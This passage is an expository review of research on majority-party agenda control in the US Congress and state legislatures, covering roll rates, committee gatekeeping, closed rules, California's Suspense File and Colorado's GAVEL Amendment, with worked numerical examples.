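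One study sorted the majority party's results on final-passage votes into four kinds. A success is a bill the party supports that passes, and a block is a bill it opposes that fails. A disappointment is a bill it supports that fails, and a roll is a bill it opposes that passes. If voters reward agenda control, a larger share of successes should help the party's candidates most, followed by blocks and then disappointments, with rolls the worst result. The analysis covered 7,289 House races and controlled for campaign spending, incumbency and how each district voted for president.

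Fortunato and Monroe found no reliable effect. They ran many versions of the analysis. All three better results appeared to help, compared with rolls, in only 10 percent of the versions, the predicted order appeared in 5 percent, and no version produced both. They also found no reliable effect when they looked only at incumbents, measured wins instead of vote shares, or gave more weight to votes taken shortly before the election.

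Cox and McCubbins call the evidence "quite conclusive", but their estimate for rolls is less certain. A roll rate one percentage point higher went with a vote share about half a point lower, which is the direction they would expect. The standard error implies a range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2, so an effect large enough to matter in close races remains possible. All the majority's candidates in a given year share the same party record, so thousands of races provide only one record per election. Those records were much alike because the majority nearly always succeeded.

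The test also leaves out the bills that never came to a vote, which are mainly what gatekeeping is supposed to control. It can show whether voters punish a party for a few more floor defeats, but not what would happen to a majority that lost control of the floor altogether.

Even so, the result is a problem for the theory, because members are supposed to give up power in return for a better record. The problem is worse because Fortunato and Monroe also estimate that candidates who had themselves been rolled more often did slightly better, by about half a point of the vote for every ten points on their roll rate. This fits Lindstädt and Vander Wielen's argument that voters punish party loyalty. Richman finds that blocking makes the majority party more likely to lose House elections. Like Fortunato and Monroe, he suggests that agenda control is a weak way to win votes, but his finding also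 implies that protecting policies this way hurts members in elections.

Algara and Ryan keep the theory but revise its account of elections. They object that Cox and McCubbins treat voters' views as fixed while the party looks for the best result it can get. In Algara and Ryan's account, the majority also chooses how partisan to make the agenda in order to influence public support, and may give up some policy gains to do so. A bill the other party likes can then reach the floor because passing it improves the majority's reputation.

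Kinnard and Patty argue that Cox and McCubbins's account of party organisation is essentially correct, but they don't answer Fortunato and Monroe's test. They extend the theory to show how elections affect whether a Speaker can credibly use appointments to keep members loyal, and apply it to McCarthy's removal as Speaker and Johnson's election to replace him.

The cartel might survive even if the party's record didn't help its members win elections. Members beyond the break-even point gain on policy whether or not voters notice, and the senior partners gain their offices. But moderates would then need another reason to support leaders who block changes they want. That makes campaign money, committee seats and the threat of punishment more important to the theory than Cox and McCubbins's emphasis on reputation suggests.

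## The floor majority rules, and gates exist because it allows them

A moderate hurt by her party's gatekeeping could join the minority and vote to end it, because the Constitution lets each chamber of Congress set its own rules. Roust concludes in a dissertation on the House that a simple majority there can do anything it wants, even change all the rules.

Sceptics about agenda control start from the fact that committees can block bills only because a floor majority allows it. In the farm aid example, a committee whose ideal is 80 keeps spending at 90 although the floor median wants 50. Every member who wants less than 70 would rather have 50 than 90. Those members are a majority, so they could take away the committee's power over the bill. If they leave it in place year after year, sceptics infer that it does them little harm or that they get something in return.

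The House built many of its gates itself. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) traces how the House's Speakers gained control over who may make a motion. Until at least 1857, members could appeal the Speaker's choice to the House. In 1879 the House accepted a report that left the choice to the Speaker's discretion, and two years later Speaker Randall refused to hear an appeal. By 1900 Speaker Henderson would call on members only if he knew what they were going to bring up. A majority could also reverse course. In 1910 insurgent Republicans joined Democrats to create the discharge petition (Niskanen Center, *Making the Rules of the House*).

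### A veto does better than a gate

Crombez and colleagues prove that a veto does better than a gate. This gives the sceptic a second argument, because a majority that wanted to protect a committee should then give it a veto rather than a gate.

With a fallback of 90, a gate leaves farm aid at 90. If the committee has a veto instead, the floor passes 70, which is no worse for the committee because 70 and 90 are both 10 away from its ideal of 80. The floor median ends up 20 from her ideal instead of 40. If the floor passes 71, the committee gains a little too.

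| Fallback | Outcome with a gate | Outcome with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 120 | 50 | 50 |

The two powers lead to different outcomes only when the fallback is between 80 and 110. With a fallback of 60, the floor wants to spend less and the committee wants to spend more, so they can't strike a bargain under either power. When the fallback is above 80, both want a cut, and a committee with a veto doesn't need the floor to promise a moderate one because it can reject a deep cut.

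A closed rule would lead to 80, so the floor median is 40 from her ideal under a gate, 30 under a closed rule and 20 under a veto. These comparisons cover only the committee and the floor median. For example, they leave out a member who wants 100 and would rather keep 90 than see 70 pass.

Crombez and colleagues surveyed governmental institutions and concluded that codified gatekeeping rights are "rare or nonexistent", although political scientists routinely build them into their models. The survey was qualitative and covered only rights written into the rules. A House committee chair without such a right can still stop a bill by never scheduling a hearing. Even Shepsle and Weingast, who defend the committees' power, wrote that its foundations are nowhere "carved in granite".

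Nobody has to vote for an informal gate, so its existence doesn't mean that a majority once preferred it to a veto. It can arise because floor time is short, which would leave most bills without a vote even if no one wanted to block them. But an informal gate is as wasteful as a formal one, since it leaves farm aid at 90 when both the committee's chair and the floor median would prefer 75.

They therefore have a reason to find something that works like a veto. Shepsle and Weingast saw a later veto in the conference, which would have let the committee release the bill safely. Now that conferences are rare, committees may be holding back some bills they would once have released.

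The majority can also have less power than the written rules suggest. *The House Discharge Procedure and Majoritarian Politics* (2007) argues that forcing a bill out of committee still requires the support of the Speaker or a majority of the Rules Committee. Members have still used the procedure more often recently. The Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026) counted eight petitions that reached the signature threshold in the current Congress.

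### What the floor gets for a closed rule

The sceptic also has to explain why majorities vote for closed rules. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that they do so because a closed rule rewards a committee for becoming expert.

In their model, nobody knows at first exactly what a policy will lead to, but everyone agrees on the odds. The floor chooses an open or a closed rule. The committee then decides whether to spend its own resources studying the subject. The floor can see whether it has done so, but only the committee learns the results. Finally, the committee proposes a bill and the floor votes.

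A simplified example shows what each side gains. Suppose farm income equals government spending plus the effect of the harvest, which is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. The floor median wants income of 100 and the committee wants 110. If no bill passes, spending is 0. If the floor doesn't know what the harvest effect will be, its best choice is to spend 100, which misses its target by 25 on average.

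Under a closed rule, a committee that has studied the harvest proposes whatever spending will bring income to 110. The floor accepts, because without the bill income would be 50 at most. The floor therefore misses its target by 10 every time.

Under an open rule, the floor can use the committee's bill as a clue to the harvest and then set spending itself. The committee wants higher income than the floor does, so it has a reason to understate the harvest. The floor knows this and doesn't trust an exact figure. The committee can credibly tell the floor only whether the harvest effect is below or above 20. The floor then spends 115 or 65 and misses its target by 14.5 on average.

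Studying the harvest also helps the committee less under an open rule, where it reduces the committee's average miss from 26 to 16.5, than under a closed rule, where it reduces it from 25 to 0. If the committee dislikes the effort of studying as much as a miss of 15, it will study only under a closed rule.

| Committee's cost of studying | Floor's average miss, open rule | Floor's average miss, closed rule |
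|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 30 | 25 | 26 |

In the last row, the committee doesn't study under either rule, so the closed rule gives it extra influence without making it better informed. The bargain is also bad for the floor if the committee's aims are too far from the floor's. A committee that wanted income of 140 would study under a closed rule, but the floor would miss its target by 40 every time and would do better to guess. Gilligan and Krehbiel prove more generally that restrictive rules benefit the floor unless preferences diverge extremely or expertise is too hard to acquire.

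The floor can also encourage expertise by making it easier to acquire or by appointing committee members whose aims are closer to its own. Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* turned this reasoning into a general alternative to the view that committees exist to trade favours. If he is right, a House acting in its own interest has good reason not to fill the agriculture committee with members who want far more farm aid than everyone else.

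The argument also depends on what kind of expertise the committee gains. Once the floor knows about the harvest, it can use that knowledge to write any farm bill it likes. But some work improves only the bill the committee has drafted. *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, a 2011 article, finds that open rules encourage more of this work than closed ones. Under an open rule, a committee that wants 65 has to make its bill good enough that the floor won't replace it with a cruder bill for 50, whereas under a closed rule with a bad fallback, even a careless bill for 65 would pass.

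A committee may also get its information from a biased lobbyist. In *Legislative committees as information intermediaries*, a closed rule is best for the legislature if the lobbyist's bias is small or moderate. If the bias is large, the legislature does better with an open rule and a committee biased against the lobbyist.

Gates can also help inform members. If the House could easily pull any bill out of committee, a committee's warning that a bill would do harm would be only talk, and members might ignore it. A committee that can hold a bill back has more reason to find out what the bill would do, and members can learn from which bills it releases. Members who reasoned this way would make it difficult but not impossible to force a bill out, so that they could still override a committee whose advice they couldn't believe. The requirement of 218 signatures on a discharge petition fits this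 explanation, but it would also suit party leaders who wanted to keep control.

### Keeping the bargain

Under a closed rule, the committee's proposed spending lets the floor infer the harvest. Once the floor has seen the farm bill, it could allow amendments, cut spending by 10 and get exactly what it wants. A committee that expects this has much less reason to study the harvest. The House could do this because its members vote on the special rule after the committee has reported its bill. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu (2012), in *Procedural Choice in Majoritarian Organizations*, object that the informational theory doesn't explain why the floor would keep the closed rule once it has the committee's information.

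Banks (1999), in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, finds that when a bill covers several issues, the floor almost always chooses a closed rule, even after seeing the bill. With only one issue, a majority will insist on amending anything but the floor median's ideal policy. With several, there is usually some policy that a majority prefers to whatever an open rule would produce. The committee can propose that policy, and the same majority then votes to bar amendments. Each closed rule has majority support, but it may lead to a policy far from the one an open rule would have produced.

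Diermeier and colleagues offer another explanation for why majorities keep unequal rules, one that doesn't depend on expertise or parties. In their model, every member starts with an equal chance to propose. Delay takes time from other issues, so whoever gets to propose can win approval for a policy other than the floor median's ideal.

Suppose the floor median is at 50, and giving members equal chances to propose would lead to 30, 50 or 70 with equal probability. A permanent chair would always produce 65. The outcome would be 13.3 from the median member's ideal on average without the chair, and 15 with him. She may still prefer the chair if outcomes far from her ideal hurt her disproportionately. For example, if the harm grows with the square of the distance, it averages 267 without the chair and is 225 with him. She could vote to remove him at any time, but that would make the outcome uncertain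 again.

Diermeier and colleagues find that a standing procedure of this kind survives every challenge if organising is easy enough or major issues come up often enough. Under these conditions, the median member has more influence over which procedure the body first adopts. *Self-enforcing Partisan Procedures*, by Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu, adds parties to the model. The right to propose then goes mainly to a few members who aren't moderates, and its allocation favours the majority party more strongly as polarisation increases.

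This makes a gate's survival weaker evidence for the sceptic's view. The median member may keep a gate because she expects the alternatives to be worse, even if policy under it is far from her ideal.

### When the minority party can compete

Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015), in *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, object that cartel theories give the minority party no rights or resources, while other theories leave parties out. In their model, members' ideal points are spread evenly along a line, which we can number from −50 to 50. The floor median is at 0, with the majority leader to the right and the minority leader to the left. A leader may offer members anything they value in exchange for their votes, such as support on a later bill.

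The first case is a majority leader who alone may make proposals and pay members for votes, under a closed rule. Suppose his ideal policy is 30 and the fallback if his proposal fails is 0. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, he couldn't move policy, because the fallback is already the floor median's ideal. With payments, his best proposal is about 27. About 36 percent of members have ideal points above 13.6 and vote for it without payment. He gets the rest of his majority by paying members between 0 and 13.6.

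Krehbiel and colleagues then allow the minority leader one amendment, which can make a large difference when the fallback is bad. If the fallback is −40 and there is no amendment, the majority leader could pass 30 without paying anyone. If the minority leader can offer 0, only members above 15 prefer 30 to the amendment, so the majority leader has to buy votes or move his bill towards the middle. They find that a single amendment significantly moderates the outcome, even though only the majority leader can pay for votes.

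In another version, the minority leader can't offer an amendment, but both leaders can pay for votes. The majority leader moves first and has to pay enough that the minority leader can't profitably buy the votes back. When the parties have similar resources, this usually costs more than the policy change is worth to him, so the fallback stays in place. Even a minority party with far fewer resources sharply limits how far the majority leader can move policy from the floor median.

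Krehbiel had earlier expected evenly matched parties to produce policy near the floor median, but in this model they are more likely to leave the fallback in place, wherever it is. The minority's resources therefore protect the floor from a majority leader who wants change, but they do little against a gatekeeper who wants to keep the fallback. Krehbiel and colleagues make what they acknowledge is a strong assumption, that members value a payment equally whichever leader offers it. If members depend on their own party's leaders for their careers, the minority's offers will be worth less to majority members.

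### Why a majority may leave a bad rule alone

*Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* (Cox and McCubbins 1993) explains why a majority might not change rules that hurt it. Once adopted, the House's standing rules allow changes only by unanimous consent, a two-thirds vote to suspend the rules, or a report from the Rules Committee. But a determined majority could override any objection and change them anyway, so Cox and McCubbins look for other reasons why it doesn't.

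A majority may keep a gate that blocks bills it wants, partly because members know what kind of policies the present rules produce and can only guess what new rules would do. Organising a new majority also takes effort. Suppose that each blocked bill is a loss of 40 to the floor median, and that rewriting the rules would mean a loss of 100 in time and goodwill. She would put up with two blocked bills but not three. In this example, the sceptic's argument limits how much harm a gate can do but doesn't rule the gate out. Cox and McCubbins note a common complaint that the difficulty of changing rules can "explain anything", because we can always say that change was hard if a rule survived and easy if it didn't.

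They put most weight on what a member would lose if her party expelled her, which they compare to a bond, a deposit she forfeits if she breaks an agreement. She would lose her committee seats, her seniority and the favours her colleagues owe her. On most committees, she would also lose the advantage of a majority staff at least twice the size of the minority's. She might not win her party's nomination again, and few independents win seats in Congress. Members who wanted to form a new majority could offer her a committee seat, but they couldn't make her district's voters loyal to a new party label.

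At the start of a Congress, the House elects a Speaker and adopts its rules before members receive their committee assignments. This order adds to the pressure on members to vote for their party's rules, because they don't yet have the committee seats they hope for.

Cox and McCubbins compare this to a vote of confidence in a parliament. In July 1993, some members of Prime Minister John Major's party helped defeat him in the House of Commons over the Maastricht Treaty on European union. He then made the treaty a matter of confidence, so that another defeat could bring down the government, and they supported him. American parties can't threaten their members this strongly, but Cox and McCubbins think the logic is similar. A member who helps bypass a gate to pass one bill also risks the other agreements that her party's control protects.

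Cox and McCubbins' evidence from the House Democrats' party rules is incomplete. Those rules explicitly bound members to support the party's choices for Speaker, committee chairs and committee seats, but contained no equally explicit duty to support the House's standing rules or the Speaker's rulings. Cox and McCubbins infer that duty, partly because majority party members almost always vote together when the House adopts its rules.

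Members may also fear committee chairs. Shepsle and Weingast report that the chair of the tax-writing committee once said of an obstructive colleague, "I wouldn't support anything he wanted, even if the deal was for everlasting happiness". A member who depends on that chair for a tax provision has reason not to challenge him, even when she and most of the House want a bill he is holding back.

This makes the sceptic's view hard to test by counting revolts. A member who accepts a gate because she fears her leaders votes the same way as one who is content with it. But if fear keeps the gate in place, the gate should be blocking bills that a majority would pass.

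## Whether gatekeeping changes what passes

A bill that stays in committee never gets a floor vote, so nobody can directly count the bills that a majority would have passed. Shor and Kistner (2023), in *Comparing Leviathans*, collected 1,019,956 bills that US state legislators introduced between 2011 and 2023, and the typical bill died without a vote of any kind. But a bill can die because few members want it, because its sponsor loses interest or because the session ends. Its death is evidence of gatekeeping only if a majority would have voted for it and someone with power over the agenda blocked it.

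Researchers have mostly looked for evidence of gatekeeping in the votes that did take place. The better studies compare votes on bills leaders could block with votes on bills they couldn't.

### Counting rolls

The usual measure is the roll rate, the share of final-passage votes in which a bill passes even though most of a party's members vote against it. Cartel theory predicts that the majority party's roll rate will be close to zero, as it is in Congress. Shor and Kistner report that fewer than 0.5 percent of final-passage votes on bills rolled the majority party between 2013 and 2021.

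The pattern holds under both parties. Republicans won the House in 1994 after 40 years of Democratic control. Carson and colleagues compared how often individual members were rolled before and after that election, and found that the new Republican leaders behaved much as the Democratic ones had. But an election also changes who votes on the floor, and a chamber with more Republicans will pass more bills that Republicans like even if nobody controls the agenda.

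A cleaner test came in the Senate in 2001, when Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party and gave the Democrats the majority. The same senators were voting, but Republicans became more likely to be on the losing side when a bill passed, and Democrats less likely. This suggests that holding the majority matters even in the Senate, where leaders have fewer formal powers than in the House. Other things also changed that year, especially after the September 11 attacks, so the switch in control may not explain the whole difference.

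A roll rate also depends on how many other votes a chamber holds. Suppose a chamber takes 500 votes and ten of them roll the majority, a rate of 2 percent. If its leaders then hold votes on another 500 bills that their party supports, the rate falls to 1 percent, although they have blocked no more unwanted bills than before. Shor and Kistner therefore prefer to count rolls rather than use the rate when they follow a chamber over time.

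Nor does every roll mean that leaders lost control, since a Speaker may accept one to avoid a shutdown.

### What preferences alone can produce

Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, modeled what roll rates would look like if members voted according to their own preferences, with some randomness, and party made no difference to what they did. He concluded that researchers who rely on roll rates overstate the influence of parties in general and of the majority relative to the minority. House data were consistent with his model.

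Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the majority party has 235 of the House's 435 seats and everyone votes. A bill that most of the majority opposes can get at most 117 votes from the majority, so it needs at least 101 of the minority's 200 to pass. A bill that most of the minority opposes may need no minority votes at all. The majority party is also more likely to contain the House's median member, so its members tend to favor the bills that most of the House favors.

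A hypothetical nine-member chamber shows how large this effect can be. The three minority members have ideal points of −40, −30 and −20, and the six majority members have ideal points of −10, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the floor median is 0. Fallbacks on different subjects are spread evenly between −100 and 100, and any bill that reaches the floor moves policy to the floor median.

With no gate, a bill rolls the majority if the fallback lies between 0 and 20, because the four members at 10 or above then prefer the fallback. This happens with 10 percent of all bills. A bill rolls the minority if the fallback lies between −60 and 0, which happens with 30 percent. The majority is therefore rolled a third as often as the minority, even though it has no leaders, no discipline and no control over the agenda.

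If the majority's leaders gain gatekeeping power and block every bill that most of their members oppose, the majority's roll rate drops to zero. The minority's rises to 33 percent, because the number of its defeats stays the same while the number of votes falls.

A third chamber also has no gate, but the majority's members largely agree. Their ideal points are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which puts the floor median at 1.

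| Majority's ideal points | Gate | Majority roll rate | Minority roll rate | Policies the gate keeps in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 40 | None | 10% | 30% | None |
| −10 to 40 | Leaders block bills that most of the party opposes | 0% | 33% | 10% |
| 0 to 5 | None | 1% | 31% | None |

The last two chambers have almost the same voting record, even though the gate in one blocks votes on a tenth of the policies that the floor would change, while every majority in the other gets its way. We therefore can't infer from a majority roll rate near zero whether a gate is strong or has little to stop.

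Krehbiel showed that low majority roll rates are weak evidence for a cartel, but not that the House has no cartel. Data that fit a model without parties may also fit a model with them, as the data from these two chambers do.

Controlling for members' preferences may not solve this problem, because researchers usually estimate preferences from votes. If leaders block floor votes on bills that would divide their party, moderates will rarely vote with the other side and will look more partisan than they are. Researchers who use these estimates may then attribute the effects of gatekeeping to preferences.

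Comparing the House with the Senate doesn't settle the matter either. The Senate has no counterpart to the House Rules Committee, and it generally doesn't require amendments to be relevant to the bill. If the Rules Committee and a relevance requirement kept majority rolls rare in the House, rolls should be more common in the Senate. But Shor and Kistner cite work by Gailmard and Jenkins and by Den Hartog and Monroe finding that the Senate's majority party is rolled about as rarely as the House's. Senate leaders may have other ways to keep bills from a vote, or, as Krehbiel argues, majority rolls may be rare with or without gatekeeping.

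### California's Suspense File

A better test compares two sets of bills before the same legislators, one that leaders can stop and one that they can't. *Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins 2010) makes this comparison in California's legislature and also examines a change of rules in Colorado.

*What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* (Kousser 2010) describes the procedure in California. The rules of both houses guaranteed each bill a hearing and a recorded vote in the committee that dealt with its subject, and a vote on the floor if it got that far. Between those stages, bills went to the Appropriations Committee, whose staff estimated what each would cost. Any bill that would cost the state $150,000 a year or more went onto a list called the Suspense File. Cheaper bills went on to the floor or to an immediate committee vote.

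The committee held the expensive bills until shortly before the deadline for reaching the floor, then took up a hundred or more of them in a single hearing. The evening before the hearing, the majority party's top leaders met with the committee's chair and staff and decided which bills would get a vote, and the rest died on the list. Committee members who resisted could lose their seats, as two senators did in 2005 and two more in 2007.

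Cox and colleagues checked which legislators had supported each bill that passed the Assembly in the 1993–94 session. Democrats had the majority, so their leaders had most reason to stop bills that would pass with the votes of Republicans and moderate Democrats. Eight of the bills that came off the Suspense File (8 percent) passed with more support from the right of the chamber than from the left, compared with 84 of the bills that had bypassed the file (14 percent).

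These counts imply about 100 bills in the first group and 600 in the second. If each bill is treated as a separate draw, the gap of six percentage points is about twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to produce it. If the share without screening had been 14 percent, as it was among the cheaper bills, about 15 center-right bills would have come off the file instead of eight. On that estimate, the Assembly's leaders kept about seven center-right bills from passing over two years. Seven expensive laws may matter a good deal, but most of the bills leaders left on the file must have died for other reasons.

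Expensive bills may also differ from cheap ones in ways that affect who votes for them, and Republicans may have sponsored fewer costly programs. Kousser acknowledges the comparison isn't perfect but gives two reasons to trust it. The two groups passed by similar average margins, 60 to 13 for bills from the Suspense File and 61 to 10 for the others. The researchers also got similar results when they compared only bills that had gone through the same committees and carried the same fiscal labels. Sponsors could still have trimmed bills to stay under $150,000, which would have put some of the bills the leaders disliked in the cheaper group.

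The voting records support the suspicion about estimated preferences. The researchers estimated each Assembly member's position twice, once from votes on Suspense File bills and once from votes on other bills. The Suspense File votes showed two separate parties with hardly anyone between them, while the other votes showed many more moderates and a smaller gap between the parties. Because the members were the same in both, some of the apparent polarization came from the leaders' choice of bills.

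The file also let leaders change bills as well as block them. When they let a bill through, they often attached amendments, and the committee voted on the bill as amended. A sponsor who wanted the bill to survive had little choice but to accept. A leader who can block a bill unless it is amended can get a policy between the existing one and the floor median. Comparing which bills passed will miss this effect, since an amended bill still counts as passed.

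### Colorado gives every bill a vote

Colorado voters ended gatekeeping in their legislature. Until 1989, a committee chair could kill a bill by ignoring it, which people at the statehouse called a pocket veto. Wayne Knox, a Democrat who spent most of his 32 years in the state House in the minority, told Colorado Public Radio's *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* (2019) that a chair "could put it in his desk and forget about it". Bills that got through the House's committees then had to pass its Rules Committee, which the Republican leaders controlled.

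Democrats tried to change these rules from inside the legislature and failed. King (2026), in *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions*, notes that a House committee shelved a resolution in 1988 that would have guaranteed every bill a vote. The committee thus used its gatekeeping power to block a proposal to remove that power. Reform groups then put much the same text on the ballot as a citizen initiative, the GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") Amendment. It won 72 percent of the vote in November 1988 and took effect the following January.

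Since the GAVEL Amendment, a committee has had to consider each bill on its merits and vote on it. SNAC's *GAVEL (Amendment)*, an archive's catalogue entry, records that the amendment also abolished the House Rules Committee and banned binding party caucuses, which commit a party's members to vote as the majority of them decides.

Kousser reports that more center-left coalitions formed in the next session. Under a Republican majority, these are the coalitions that leaders would want to prevent. Shor and Kistner, describing the same research, say that guaranteed votes went with a higher majority roll rate in both states. The increase seems to have been modest. Wikisum's *What polarizes parties*, unsigned graduate students' notes on a 2005 draft, calls the results on rolls very weak because rolls were rare either way. The note-taker found the direction of policy more convincing, since Colorado's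 Republican majority let through far more bills that moved policy to the left once it had lost its gate. (The archive doesn't vouch for the notes' accuracy, so they are worth less than the published findings.)

The Colorado comparison has an advantage over California's because it covers bills of every kind. But the amendment that ended the pocket veto and the Rules Committee, which leaders had used to keep bills off the floor, also ended binding caucuses, which were a means of party discipline. A moderate Republican who voted with Democrats in 1989 may have done so because the bill had reached the floor, or because her party could no longer commit her to vote against it.

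Another difficulty is that voters in the same election limited each regular session to 120 days, and King's memorandum shows that the limit took effect on the same day as GAVEL. A shorter session leaves less floor time, which could affect the bills members pursue. Cox and colleagues treat legislators' preferences as constant across the change of rules, but even if that is right, the gatekeeping rules weren't the only ones that changed.

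GAVEL didn't end the majority's advantage either. A committee can still vote down a bill its members dislike, as long as it does so openly. Wikisum's *Party Power or Preferences?*, a set of notes on the published article, points out that the majority did far better than the minority in both states even where leaders had no agenda control. The note-taker concluded that persuasion by leaders and party unity must matter more than formal power. But the spread-out chamber of nine members has neither, and its minority is still rolled three times as often as its majority. Comparing the two states can show how much gatekeeping added to whatever advantage the majority already had.

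### The same rules, different majorities

The American states allow a broader comparison because their 99 legislative chambers have different rules. Anzia and Jackman studied all 50 states in 1999–2000. According to Shor and Kistner's summary, majority rolls were less common in chambers where the majority party chose committee members, where committees could block bills, and where majority leaders set the calendar. A later study by Jackman found that the majority's gatekeeping power was weaker where the full chamber had to approve committee members or could use a discharge petition to take a bill from a committee.

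The gatekeeping models predict these differences, which appear across many more legislatures than the two Cox and colleagues studied. But the studies compare different places, mostly at one time. A state that lets committees block bills may also have a more united majority party, and a united party would have few rolls under any rules. Causation could even run the other way, if united parties are more willing to give their leaders strong powers.

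Shor and Kistner followed the same chambers over 12 years, using 687,415 floor votes. Majority parties were rolled on 1.2 percent of these, compared with less than half a percent in Congress. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the state figure includes procedural votes and amendments. More surprisingly, Republican majorities had an average roll rate of 1.6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Democratic ones.

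| Chamber or group | Majority party | Majority roll rate |
|---|---|---|
| All state chambers, 2011–2023 | Republican | 1.6% |
| All state chambers, 2011–2023 | Democratic | 0.4% |
| Texas | Republican | About 5% |
| New Hampshire House, before 2013 | Republican | 4.5% |
| New Hampshire House, 2013–14 | Democratic | 0.9% |
| New Hampshire House, after the 2014 election | Republican | 20% |

Republicans had controlled both chambers in Texas for about two decades, yet most of them were still on the losing side of roughly one floor vote in 20, because a few Republicans joined the Democrats. That is a striking failure if the majority party's main power is to keep bills that most of its members oppose from coming up.

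The New Hampshire figures come from a single chamber, so a difference in rules between Republican and Democratic states can't explain them. In most states where both parties had held a majority during the period, Republican majorities were rolled more often than Democratic ones. Exceptions included Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Arkansas.

In Colorado, GAVEL guaranteed every bill a committee vote throughout the period, whichever party was in charge, yet Republican majorities were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones. Democrats evidently didn't need the pocket veto to avoid being rolled. Rules may still affect how often a given majority loses, as Cox and colleagues found, but majorities under the same rule can lose at very different rates.

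Shor and Kistner also compared bills by their sponsors' party. Bills with only Democratic sponsors rolled Republican majorities at a rate of 5.8 percent, while bills with only Republican sponsors rolled Democratic majorities at a rate of 1.2 percent. The 5.8 percent is hard to reconcile with a Republican cartel, because a chair who can block bills would be expected to stop the other party's first. Even bills with only Republican sponsors rolled Republican majorities at a rate of 0.9 percent, which points to divisions within the party.

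Most of the members who joined these coalitions were the ones we would expect. The third of Republicans furthest to the left voted to roll their own party in 1.8 percent of votes, the middle third in 1.0 percent, and the most conservative third in 0.4 percent. If left and right were all that mattered, the most conservative members shouldn't have sided with the other party against most of their own, so some of these votes must have been about something else.

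Aldrich and Rohde's theory predicts that majority leaders will control the agenda better as the parties polarize. Shor and Kistner found the opposite under Republican majorities. The distance between the two parties' medians ranged from 0.26 to 3.3 on their scale, and a one-unit increase within a chamber was associated with about 33 more rolls in a two-year period. They found no such change under Democratic majorities.

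They suggest that most of a party may have moved away from the center while a moderate wing stayed behind. That would widen the blocked range, so most of the party would oppose more of the bills the floor wants. Leaders with strong gatekeeping power would block these additional bills and still have no rolls, while the bills would pass if that power were weak.

On this reasoning, Democratic leaders in the states could block bills and Republican leaders could not, an interpretation that Shor and Kistner also consider. Another possibility is that moderate Democrats moved with the rest of their party, leaving few additional bills to block. However, Shor and Kistner found that divided Republican parties were rolled more often, while divisions among Democrats made little difference. This is some evidence that Democratic leaders had more gatekeeping power.

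They don't claim to know why the parties differ, but their results at least rule out the simplest version of cartel theory, in which any majority party keeps its roll rate at zero. Howard and Provins (2026), in *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design*, also caution that majority parties may not always work as the standard theories predict.

On the floor, Republican majorities defeated more of the bills they opposed than Democratic majorities did. A party has to defeat a bill there only if nobody has stopped it in committee, so the higher number may mean that Republican committees let more unwanted bills through rather than that Republican majorities were stronger.

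### What donors think a leader is worth

Bills that leaders block never get a vote, but researchers can study political donations instead. If leaders decide which bills advance, interest groups should give more to a legislator when she becomes a leader, even if she never casts a decisive vote.

Leaders differ from other members in many ways, so Fouirnaies and Hall compare changes in donations rather than totals. Suppose a legislator raises $100,000 from interest groups before her promotion and $250,000 after it, while similar members who aren't promoted go from $100,000 to $130,000 over the same period. The promotion then accounts for an extra $120,000. Fouirnaies and Hall find that groups move large amounts of money to new leaders, and they conclude that leaders are powerful. They add that leaders get their power from their fellow party members, so the majority party must be powerful too.

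The method assumes that, without the promotion, the legislator's donations would have followed the same path as her colleagues'. But she might have been a rising figure whom donors would have backed anyway. Fouirnaies and Hall test this assumption and find that their results hold under other approaches.

It is harder to tell why donors give. A donor may want a bill stopped, or may want one written, amended or moved up the calendar. Leaders also pass money on to colleagues in close races, so some donors may be giving to a leader to support the whole party. The contributions are good evidence that interest groups, which have reason to know, think a leader's position is valuable, but they don't show how much of that value comes from gatekeeping or whether donors get the policies they want.

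### Whether policy moves

Roll rates and donations don't measure how well state laws match what voters want. Kousser describes a study by Lax and Phillips that compared laws with public opinion in 39 policy areas. California gave its typical voter the preferred policy in more areas than any other state. Where it didn't, its policy was nearly always to the left of what that voter wanted.

Kousser thinks the Suspense File is partly responsible, because it helps Democratic leaders stop bills that would move policy to the right. The errors are in the direction this would produce, but a legislature whose median member is to the left of the median voter would make the same errors without gatekeeping. And a state whose leaders had unusual power to kill bills still had policies that matched its voters' views better than other states' policies matched theirs. Either the leaders used that power against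 popular bills less often than the model implies, or most of the policies voters favored didn't depend on bills the leaders wanted to stop.

Another approach is to test whether policy changes when a different party takes control. Caughey et al. (2017) reviewed earlier studies of the states and found that many had detected an effect only for certain offices, policies or states, or under particular conditions. A gate mainly preserves existing law, so a party that takes over a chamber may change little at first even if it has considerable power to block. We might expect clearer results if each new majority immediately used its gate to protect a different set of policies. A change of control also brings new members, new proposals and sometimes a new governor, so even a clear change in policy wouldn't prove that gatekeeping had caused it.

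When models of lawmaking were tested against nearly two decades of state policy, those built around the chamber's median member and the governor's powers fit the outcomes best. The results suggest that the majority party has less influence than cartel theory claims, as sceptics have argued. They are also more direct evidence about policy than any roll rate.

It can still be consistent with what happened to California's expensive bills. In the nine-member chamber, gatekeeping blocks a tenth of the changes that the floor wants. The blocked policies all lie between 0 and 20 on a scale from −100 to 100, so their average distance from the floor median is only 10. Across all policies, the average distance is just 1, so a researcher looking at policy as a whole would easily miss the gatekeeping. The effect would be much larger if the majority's median were further from the floor's, because more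 policies would be blocked and they would lie further from the floor median on average. With a majority median at 30 and leaders who block changes to every policy between 0 and 60, gatekeeping would stop 30 percent of the changes the floor wants, and the average distance across all policies would rise to 9.

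## Whether a majority can force a vote

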